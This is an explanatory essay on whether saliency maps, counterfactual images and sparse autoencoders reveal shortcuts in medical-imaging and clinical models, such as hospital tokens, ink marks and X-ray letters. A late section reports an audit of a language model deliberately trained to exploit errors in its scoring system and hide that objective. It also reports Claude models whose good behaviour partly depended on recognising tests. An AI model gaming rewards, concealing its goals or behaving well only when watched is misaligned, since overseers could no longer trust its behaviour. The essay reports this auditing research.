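A useful comparison would be to ask the same language model, without any features, which shortcuts a model for collapsed lungs might learn. Its answer would very probably include the drain. The features would then add something only if they revealed shortcuts missing from that answer, perhaps the text and the image borders.

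### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault gives researchers a correct answer to compare with, but they choose the fault, and planted faults differ systematically from natural ones. The planted shortcuts were very strong. A tag that changes the prediction for more than 85% of images is far easier to detect than a cue with a small effect, like the chest drains in MedCLIP. The tag and the stripes were also each confined to one part of the image. A natural cue may be spread over the whole image, like the look of a portable scanner, or be partly legitimate, like a patient's posture, which can reflect how ill the patient is.

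Failures in these tests are therefore more likely than successes to carry over to real models. If people don't notice that a model relies on an obvious pair of stripes, they will probably miss something subtler. Expert viewers are an exception, because a radiologist might recognise a drain at once and know why it matters, while a blurred background means nothing to anyone.

The tests also can't say how common each type of fault is, and the value of a clean result depends on this. Suppose that 30% of models have a serious shortcut. A reviewer who looks through saliency maps finds 80% of shortcuts that resemble a tag and 10% of those that resemble a blur, and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy models. These numbers are invented. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with a new model. If all natural shortcuts resemble tags, the chance that the model has one is now

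(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

If they all resemble blurs, it is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

In the second case, a clean review makes a fault slightly more likely, because the reviewer raises the alarm more often for models without faults than for faulty ones. Tests with planted faults can estimate the 80%, 10% and 20% figures, at least for the reviewers and models tested, but the mix of natural faults has to come from studies of real models.

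## Faults found and missed in real medical models

Planted faults can't show which faults occur naturally. That requires looking at models built to detect disease. For a handful of these, published studies document what first suggested a fault, what visualisation added and what established whether the fault was real.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A convolutional network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

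There was a second oddity. Tested on each hospital separately, the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did better on the mixture than on either part. The labels marked 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH's. (Part of the gap came from labelling, because at Mount Sinai a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia was enough.) In the mixed test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. For a score that can take only two values, the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

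(0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

A program that knows the hospital and never looks at the lungs would get this score.

The researchers trained a separate network to test whether it could identify the hospital from an X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

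These heatmaps don't come from the pneumonia model, so they show that the cue was available but not that the pneumonia model used it. They also understate the problem, because the team adjusted the example maps to show only the most influential regions. The team also checked each of the grid's 49 cells separately in 100 NIH X-rays. In an average X-ray, each of 36 cells was enough on its own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A developer who saw the map and covered the tokens would have left most of the cue in place.

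The best evidence of reliance came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
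| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, all four networks trained on unbalanced data did worse than the one trained on balanced data. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but for each of the four unbalanced sets the difference between the training hospitals and Indiana is too large to be due to chance.

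Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found out why by looking through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

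### Ink beside a mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether ink misled a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the inked photographs to show only the lesion.

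| Photographs | Melanomas found, of 23 | Harmless moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUROC fell by less than 0.05, because it depends only on how the lesions rank against one another, and the ink tended to raise all the scores. A buyer who compared only AUROCs could easily have missed the fault.

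The team also made heatmaps from pixel gradients, which linked the false alarms to the ink. The heatmaps were consistent with the comparison of photographs but added little to it, since the lesions were the same in both sets and the team had deliberately varied the ink. Ink doesn't explain why the network did better on the cropped photographs than on the photographs without ink. Other things in the surrounding skin may also have misled it, or the closer view may simply have helped. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the training photographs of melanomas contained more ink, but the comparison doesn't test this.

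### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The teams often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model of this type. They took 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH.

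The model again raised suspicion on outside data, losing half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The researchers ruled out two harmless explanations. Simpler models did no better, and performance did not improve when only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 were counted as positive.

DeGrave and colleagues then used two kinds of picture to look for the cause. The first was a saliency map made with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, and its edges. They chose the method partly for its theoretical guarantees. The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues later proved covers this family of methods, so the maps needed a separate check.

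The second kind came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network alters images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learned to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers on the altered images, so these changes included most of what the classifiers relied on.

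To test the letters on their own, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap divided the odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) by about 280 in the positive X-ray and multiplied them by about a million in the negative one. In log odds, this was a fall of 5.63 and a rise of 13.85. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect in the positive X-ray, and only four did in the negative one. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700.

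These results are for individual images, and a large change in the odds need not change the diagnosis. If the model's initial odds were one in a billion, multiplying them by a million would raise them only to one in a thousand. But the swap shows that the output depended on the letters, which a saliency map alone cannot establish.

The study also gives the best argument for using pictures as well as outside data. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both collections, so a model could use it as a shortcut and still do fairly well in Spain. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a model that used sex would pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation alone may not be enough and that models should be explainable before they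 are used clinically. Their results support the first conclusion, but the second goes further than the evidence, because the same kind of map may fail to reveal a different shortcut, and a patient's sex isn't in one spot that a map could highlight.

Other COVID-19 studies have found possible shortcuts, though less conclusively. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps of X-rays from Leeds highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, as well as clinically relevant regions. The paper describes this as possible reliance on those artefacts. A tube can also be a sign of how ill a patient is, so testing whether a model relies on it would require editing it out and running the model again. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identified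 image contrast and sharpness as shortcuts. These are properties of the whole X-ray, so if a model used them, a heatmap would have no particular region to highlight.

*Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a network for telling drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis. Both its Grad-CAM maps and its results on outside data suggested a fault. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 in cross-validation to 0.65 on X-rays from a country it hadn't trained on. The maps overlapped little with the lesions that radiologists had marked, and a network of the same design could identify which country an X-ray came from. Training the network to locate lesions as well raised the AUROC on the unseen country only to 0.68, so finding the mismatch between maps and lesions didn't lead to an easy fix.

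### Altered photographs shown to dermatologists

A heatmap shows which part of an image a model is sensitive to, but not which feature of that part. If it highlights a mole, the model might be responding to the colour, the border or a hair. *CPathOGen* (2026) makes the same point about tissue slides, where a highlighted region contains cells of many shapes and the hospital's particular stain.

DeGrave and Lee addressed this in a later study with Zhuo Ran Cai, Joseph Janizek and Roxana Daneshjou, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. For each classifier, they used a generative model to produce counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a photograph that receive a different prediction. Dermatologists then compared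 the versions and described in medical terms what had changed.

The classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A pair of photographs can show a change in colour balance, which a heatmap can't. Dermatologists were essential for judging whether a change in pigment is medically relevant.

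The generative model that produces a counterfactual image may change several things at once, and the image doesn't show how much each contributed to the new prediction. With CPathOGen, which is used on tissue slides, the user instead starts by requesting a specific change, such as a different cell density. Once the software has checked that the new image has that change, the user records how the model's prediction differs. This needs no access to the model's internals.

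### Race in X-rays

In one well-known case, saliency maps failed to explain what a model had learned. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't read from a scan. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest and other X-rays, including images from outside hospitals, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

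The saliency maps showed no particular part of the body that could explain how the networks predicted race, so the team had to rule out explanations one by one. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diseases recorded for each patient with 0.61, so neither accounted for the networks' performance. Networks could still predict race from separate parts of the image, and even from X-rays filtered so heavily that a radiologist would no longer recognise them as X-rays.

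The information was nearly everywhere in the image, as with the hospital cue in Zech's X-rays, and a map of important regions is of little use for a cue of that kind. The edited images ruled out several explanations but did not establish one.

The networks in this study were trained to predict race. The results are alarming because a network trained to detect disease could pick up the same information, and a doctor wouldn't notice. But the results don't show that any such network uses race in its diagnoses.

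### Encoding without reliance

Researchers often train a probe to predict race from the internal features of a frozen disease model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that the model uses race for its diagnoses, because the probe may use information that the model's final layer ignores.

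Comparing error rates between groups isn't enough either. On two public collections of chest X-rays, disease models had different rates of missed cases and false alarms for different racial groups. Part of the difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups were more similar in composition and disease rates. To test whether a model relies on race, they recommend combining such resampling with training a network on disease, sex and race together. They also recommend inspecting the internal representations, using scatter plots and statistics, to see whether the directions that separate sick from healthy patients also separate the racial groups.

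Tissue slides provide an even clearer example of information that a network encodes but may not need. Pathologists increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled slides and then adapted to particular tasks. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested eleven networks, most of them foundation models, on breast cancer slides from four hospitals. Scatter plots of one model's internal representations showed clear clusters by hospital. Someone who saw only these plots might conclude that the model's diagnoses couldn't be trusted at other hospitals.

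Zhang then added a small network that transforms the representations, and trained two classifiers on the result, one for the type of cancer and one for the hospital. The training adjusts the small network so that the first classifier succeeds and the second fails. These are the AUROCs for four of the models:

| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Cancer type, before | Cancer type, after |
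|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| UNI2-H | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| UNI | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The AUROC for cancer type changed by no more than 0.02 for any of the eleven models. Even when a classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from a model, the model contained enough other information to tell the two types of cancer apart.

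This doesn't prove that the original classifiers made no use of the hospital, because Zhang trained new ones after removing the information. The study also used only 80 slides, chosen to balance cancer types and hospitals, so knowing the hospital would have helped little. The result might have been different with training data like Zech's, where one hospital had almost thirty times as much disease as the other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the same approach maintained or improved diagnosis on slides from several centres, especially on unfamiliar data. Any improvement would suggest some reliance on the hospital, since removing information that a classifier doesn't use shouldn't help it.

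Two further studies show how common it is for models to encode where an image came from. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), simple classifiers could tell from the representations of blood cells which of four scanners had produced the image. Averaged over eleven models, they were right 99.7% of the time, and 99.0% even among cells of a single type. They identified the cell type less reliably (89.1%). *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) concerns stomach tissue. Subtracting each hospital's average representation lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 91.0% to 70.9%. Always guessing the largest hospital would give 52%. A more thorough method lowered the accuracy to between 57% and 59% but did not improve diagnosis any further, so the remaining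 traces of the hospital were apparently irrelevant to the diagnosis.

There is also evidence that pathology models rely on which medical centre an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same centre. A classifier that had learned only biology should be no more likely to confuse images from the same centre than images from different ones. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that measures the robustness of a model's representations and of its output. Measuring them separately is sensible because a model's representations can score badly without the model making many more errors. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, says the hospital a sample comes from can mislead current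 pathology models.

### When removing information hurts

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) points out that removing age from a model's representations may make its diagnoses worse even if the model did not use age as a shortcut. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing the traces of age may also remove part of the evidence for glaucoma.

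Sharma's test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of about the same age, so that age no longer predicts the diagnosis. If age was a shortcut, removing it should now cost nothing. If ageing and disease really look alike, removing age should still hurt. Removing any two directions from a representation can cost some accuracy, so Sharma also removes directions computed from randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and subtracts the average loss:

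excess loss = loss from removing real age and sex − loss from removing shuffled age and sex

PAPILA is a collection of 420 eye photographs in which the healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma. Removing age and sex information lowered the AUROC of three models on this collection by 0.032, 0.057 and 0.090. In 79 pairs matched by age, Sharma no longer detected a loss. On a larger collection, one model still lost 0.012 after matching by age. Shuffled information accounted for about 0.004 of this, leaving an excess of 0.008. The excess practically disappeared when Sharma also matched the pairs by sex, and the same happened with enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. An auditor who had matched only by age would have mistaken a sex shortcut for a real biological overlap.

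The test can miss an overlap worth less than about 0.005 in AUROC, and 79 pairs is a small sample. It also covers simple classifiers that Sharma trained on top of the foundation models, not finished products. But one of its measures, the correlation between score and age among people without glaucoma, needs only the scores from a product. Because nobody in this group has glaucoma, the higher rate of the disease in older people can't explain a score that rises with age. When Sharma trained one of the foundation models further on PAPILA, this correlation nearly doubled while the AUROC stayed the same.

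Whether a network relies on a piece of information therefore depends on the training data as well as the network. Müller and Berens (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Their tests included detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. How much the networks relied on the shortcut depended on how strongly it was linked to the condition in the training data. The most effective remedy combined rebalancing that data with separating information about the condition from information about the shortcut inside the network. Inspecting the representations was modestly useful, because it revealed differences between remedies that the accuracy figures didn't show.

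### How far case reports can be trusted

These are all individual cases, and journals don't receive a random sample of them. Suppose twenty teams notice something suspicious in their models' saliency maps, five of the suspicions hold up when tested, and only those five teams publish. Readers will find five reports in which a map led to a real fault and none in which it misled anyone, although three quarters of the suspicions were wrong. Nobody knows the real numbers, because few teams record how many highlighted regions turned out to be harmless. False alarms are probably common outside the laboratory, because in the experiments with planted faults, healthy models' maps often highlighted the planted tag too.

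The published cases also favour faults that people can name. A metal token, violet ink and a letter on an X-ray all make convincing illustrations, but a slight difference in sharpness doesn't. A team that can't explain why its model performs poorly elsewhere may never find out that sharpness was the cause. Striking failures, such as the one involving race, do get published, but maps that merely show nothing useful rarely do.

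Many faults probably go unnoticed because most models are never tested on data from other hospitals. In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the first sign of a fault came from such a test. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%). Only 10 reported whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate or how uncertain it was.

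To estimate more fairly how much the pictures help, reviewers would need to examine a series of models not selected for their faults, record every suspicion before they knew the external results, and then test each suspicion by editing images or comparing subgroups. They would also need to count the suspicions that were not confirmed and the faults that no one had suspected.

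## Sparse autoencoders on medical and language models

A saliency map shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but the viewer has to work out which feature of that area mattered. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into a short list of features that can be named, such as "chest tube placement". These names can be wrong, and even a correctly named feature may have no influence on the output. Studies of medical models have dealt with these two problems in very different ways.

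- **Scans.** Wesp and colleagues studied two networks that turn CT and MRI slices into lists of numbers. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, studied the chest X-ray model MedCLIP. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which drafts reports on chest X-rays.
- **Health records.** Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a small model that predicts the next event in a patient's record. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* covers another record model, trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection from one American hospital. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used MIMIC-IV discharge notes to predict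 death within 30 days.
- **Tissue slides.** Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, studied Virchow2, a large pathology model. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, predicted whether prostate cancer would return.

| Study | Source of the names | Check on the names | Effect of changing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma, a medical language model that reads images | A separate run of MedGemma | No test |
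| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma | MedGemma | No test |
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text alone | A language model, on new examples | More unintended than intended changes |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | The researchers, from the codes that activated a feature most | No separate check | No clear difference from random features |
| *Probing Clinical Concepts* | A language model | Diagnosis groups held back for the purpose | Measurable effects on other features |
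| Mu and Chen | Gemini, a language model | Agreement between three runs of Gemini | Mostly better predictions after blocking "artefact" features |
| Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues | Pathologists | Pathologists, and gene activity for some features | Most "tumour" results became "normal" |
| Witte and colleagues | No names; a classifier picked out scanner-related features | Example images | Gains of about one percentage point, but not on all data |

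### Ten features instead of 1,536 numbers

Wesp and colleagues used 909,873 slices from 1,844 scans and held out all the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. The tasks involved recognising anatomy. Classifiers using all 1,536 numbers from BiomedParse, a medical network, reached an AUROC of 0.907, and ten features recovered 87.8% of that. For DINOv3, a network trained on general images, ten features recovered 82.4% of an AUROC of 0.912.

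These percentages look better than they are. A coin toss, with its AUROC of 0.5, would already "recover" 0.5/0.907, or 55%. The ten BiomedParse features reach about 0.796, so the share of the performance above chance that they keep is

(0.796 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5) ≈ 73%

With ten features, the figure for DINOv3 is 61%, which is still high for so few. But the scans showed normal anatomy and excluded diseased patients, so the result doesn't show that ten features would be enough to detect a collapsed lung. Using more features didn't recover the full AUROC. The best settings recovered 90.2% of it for BiomedParse and 93.0% for DINOv3, so a hospital that replaced the original numbers with readable features would lose some accuracy.

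### Who checks the names

Language models wrote most of the feature names, and often the same model then tested them. In the study of CT and MRI slices, MedGemma described the 100 features in each network that responded most specifically to particular organs. A separate run of MedGemma, given the same images, picked the right description out of five for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features. Guessing would give 20 in each network. This result shows only that the descriptions fit the images that activate the features most strongly.

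Renzulli and colleagues set a harder test, in which MedGemma had to use a feature's name to distinguish images that activated the feature from images that didn't. Excluding duplicates, 21 features passed with an accuracy above 70% (guessing gives 50%), compared with two of MedCLIP's own units. However, the autoencoder had 8,192 features and the layer had 512 units, so a smaller share of features passed (0.26%) than of units (0.39%). One of the 21 names also combined a severe collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place", two things that a developer worried about the chest-drain shortcut needs to separate.

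The best estimate of how many features one can name comes from MAIRA-2, because Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly all of its features rather than a selection. GPT-4o wrote the names from the text that accompanied the X-rays, since the researchers doubted that it could read the images. A language model then used each name to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which is high only if the predictions catch most of the activating examples and raise few false alarms. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96. A model that could read X-rays might name more of the features.

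Human experts can also disagree about what a feature represents. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the example of a feature that responds to chest pain, to a particular part of the heart tracing, and to troponin, a protein that rises when the heart is damaged. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". They recommend that researchers record such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

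Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues showed pathologists the real images that activated a feature most strongly, along with artificial images in which software had gradually strengthened the feature. The pathologists confirmed that the features corresponded to recognisable tissue patterns. The artificial images make subtle differences easier to see, but some of what they show may come from the model that generated them, as with some feature visualisations.

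Checks that don't depend on someone's reading of an image are more convincing, because they can show that a feature has been misnamed. The pathology team compared features with gene activity at the same spots in the tissue. The most influential feature in their tumour detector, which seemed to represent tumour cells, had a correlation of 0.49 with the activity of a gene typical of epithelial tissue, where carcinomas start. These data came from only four patients. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports single features that rose and fell with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, and no such features in a network trained on ordinary photographs. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) extends this idea by scoring whole models on whether they contain a sparse feature that follows a type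 of cell. It criticises earlier work for taking the meaning of features from human review or cell annotations, one model at a time.

### Changing a feature

If a feature represents fluid around the lungs, strengthening it should add a mention of fluid to MAIRA-2's report and leave the rest unchanged. Bouzid and colleagues tested this with many well-named features on 7,906 chest X-ray studies. They added the feature's direction to the activations at every step while the model wrote, then used a language model to assess how the report had changed.

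The results were poor. Even with the feature that did best on this measure, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no other. With the fluid feature, 27.4% of reports showed the intended change together with unintended ones. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change. In one example, the researchers strengthened a feature named for notifying someone of findings by telephone. The new report didn't mention a telephone call, but it included a small collapsed lung that the original report had ruled out.

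Some of these failures have explanations other than a wrong feature name. The intervention can't add fluid to a report that already describes it, and if the original report was vague, any more detailed version counts as a large change. The intervention was also crude, because it pushed the same feature by the same amount at every word. But even though the names had passed a test on new examples, they didn't predict what the features would do.

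Sainsbury and colleagues tested a more specific prediction about warfarin, a blood thinner that raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. If certain features represent a high INR, switching them off should weaken the rise that FlatASCEND predicts for patients who take warfarin. In three of four experiments, switching them off changed the predicted rise more than switching off random features did on average, but in one of those three the rise got stronger. All four results fell within the range that random features produced.

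The tissue models gave clearer results. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues examined a detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes and used Integrated Gradients to rank its features by their influence on each result. They then tested 1,000 images that the detector had classified as tumour, and switching off only the top five features changed more than 80% of them to "normal". The detector therefore relied on a handful of features. The two most influential ones showed tumour cells, the second together with lymphocytes, which is what a pathologist would hope to find. However, the test included only images that the detector had already classified as tumour, so it does not show how many tumours the detector misses.

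### Removing unwanted features

A developer may also want to remove features that a model shouldn't use. Mu and Chen did this for clinical notes, where a model can learn from templates and separators instead of the patient's condition. They had Gemini label each feature three times, and blocked a feature during training only if Gemini classified it every time as an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality.

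The AUROC rose in five of eight comparisons with ordinary training and fell slightly in three. Blocking an equal number of features that Gemini had linked to mortality made predictions worse, as expected from the labels. So the labels contained real information, although no clinician had checked them. The largest gain in AUROC was from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the artefacts from the text before training, without looking inside the model, gave 0.855 in the same setting. This simpler method did less well in most of the other settings. The main reason for removing such artefacts is to make the model work better at other hospitals, but the study can't show whether it does, because all the notes came from one hospital.

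Witte and colleagues tested their models on tissue images prepared in unfamiliar ways. They trained a classifier to tell two scanners apart and masked the features it relied on to recognise one of them. Masking 256 of 3,840 features raised the average AUROC on the two familiar scanners by 1.18 percentage points, but using the autoencoder without masking anything accounted for 0.93 of those points. On four unfamiliar sets of images, the same masking left the average 0.39 points below that of the original network. Masking 3,500 features raised it by 0.75 points, although one of the four sets still did worse. It is hard to describe this as the selective removal of scanner information, because it masks over 90% of the features.

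An unwanted cue may also have no corresponding feature. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a classifier that partly relied on a known confounder in pathology images, although no feature correlated with that confounder. A validator who read the list of features would have found nothing about the confounder and might have concluded that the model didn't use it. The post also reports that blocking other undesirable features lowered overall performance.

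### Random networks and simple probes

The random-weights check for saliency maps can also be applied to features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features got about the same automated interpretability scores as those from trained models. This can happen because text has a lot of structure before any model processes it. Each word enters the network as its own pattern of numbers, so a feature for a single word can exist even if the language model is untrained.

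Wesp and colleagues ran a similar control on medical images, with partly reassuring results. Features from a random version of BiomedParse gave an AUROC of only 0.606 to 0.651. A score for how specifically features respond to particular organs ranged from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network and from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, depending on the settings. For the trained BiomedParse it ranged from 0.036 to 0.394, so at some settings its features were no more specific than those of a random network. They didn't run the naming test on the random network, which would have been the most direct answer to Heap and colleagues.

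A second doubt is whether the features work any better than a simple probe on the original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks for language models, including tasks with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the data between training and testing. The features gave no consistent advantage. They helped to spot spurious correlations and bad labels, but simpler methods could do the same. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better than the features at detecting harmful requests, especially kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

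The health-record study from 2026 points in the same direction. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths from FlatASCEND's features, from its original activations, and from simple counts of the events in each record. These are the AUROCs:

| Patients and period observed | Features | Original activations | Counts of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 208 hospitals, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
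| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

In two of the three groups, the features did worse than counting. When the researchers included the whole hospital stay, the features scored higher on MIMIC-IV, with 0.997 against 0.975 for the activations. But a complete record contains events that reveal the outcome, such as orders for comfort care. Reporting only the results from complete records could have made the features look like an improvement.

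The features also varied between training runs. Across three runs with different random starting points, only 21% of the features in the main layer studied appeared every time. The single feature that best predicted death combined high troponin with a high white-cell count, which makes medical sense. But a hospital that wrote this feature into its documentation couldn't count on finding it again after retraining the autoencoder.

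*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results. If a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is the better tool. Features are useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of. The 2026 pathology study has a possible example. Two features showing tumour cells that bulge into the spaces inside glands were more active in lung cancers with an EGFR mutation, which affects the choice of drug. The correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33 in 530 patients, too weak to replace a genetic test. The slides also came from the collection the team had used to train the autoencoder, so the finding needs a test on new patients.

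This division of labour seems right for medical models too. A probe is enough to find out whether a network encodes chest drains. The case for features would be much stronger if they regularly led developers to shortcuts nobody had thought to check for, but the studies so far contain few clear examples of this.

### An audit of a language model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault without knowing what it was. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, the scoring system supposedly favoured recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate made no sense. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Four teams that knew only that something might be wrong then had up to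 three days to investigate.

Three teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Sparse autoencoder features were among the tools that led to success, largely as an index to the training data. An auditor could start from an odd behaviour, look up which features were active, and search for training documents that activated the same features. Some of those documents described the scoring errors.

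This is better evidence that features are useful than a set of well-named examples, because the auditors had to find something they didn't already know. But the successful teams also questioned the model and searched its training data, so the contest doesn't show how they would have done without the features. Four teams and one model are also a small sample. The difference in access matters more for hospitals and banks. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet has the same access as the team that failed, and usually less expertise.

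Developers can access their models' internals, and some now study internal features before a release. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic described features related to recognising that a situation was a test. When researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This intervention matters to anyone who validates a model by testing it, because good behaviour in a test may partly depend on the model recognising the test. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) used features more descriptively. During training, the model sometimes wavered between the right answer to a problem and a wrong one that the training rewarded, and features labelled as panic and anxiety were active at the time. Their activity does not show what caused the wavering. A bank that builds on one of these models can learn something about its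 general behaviour from such reports, but still has to measure how often the model misreads an income statement.

### Evidence for a product in use

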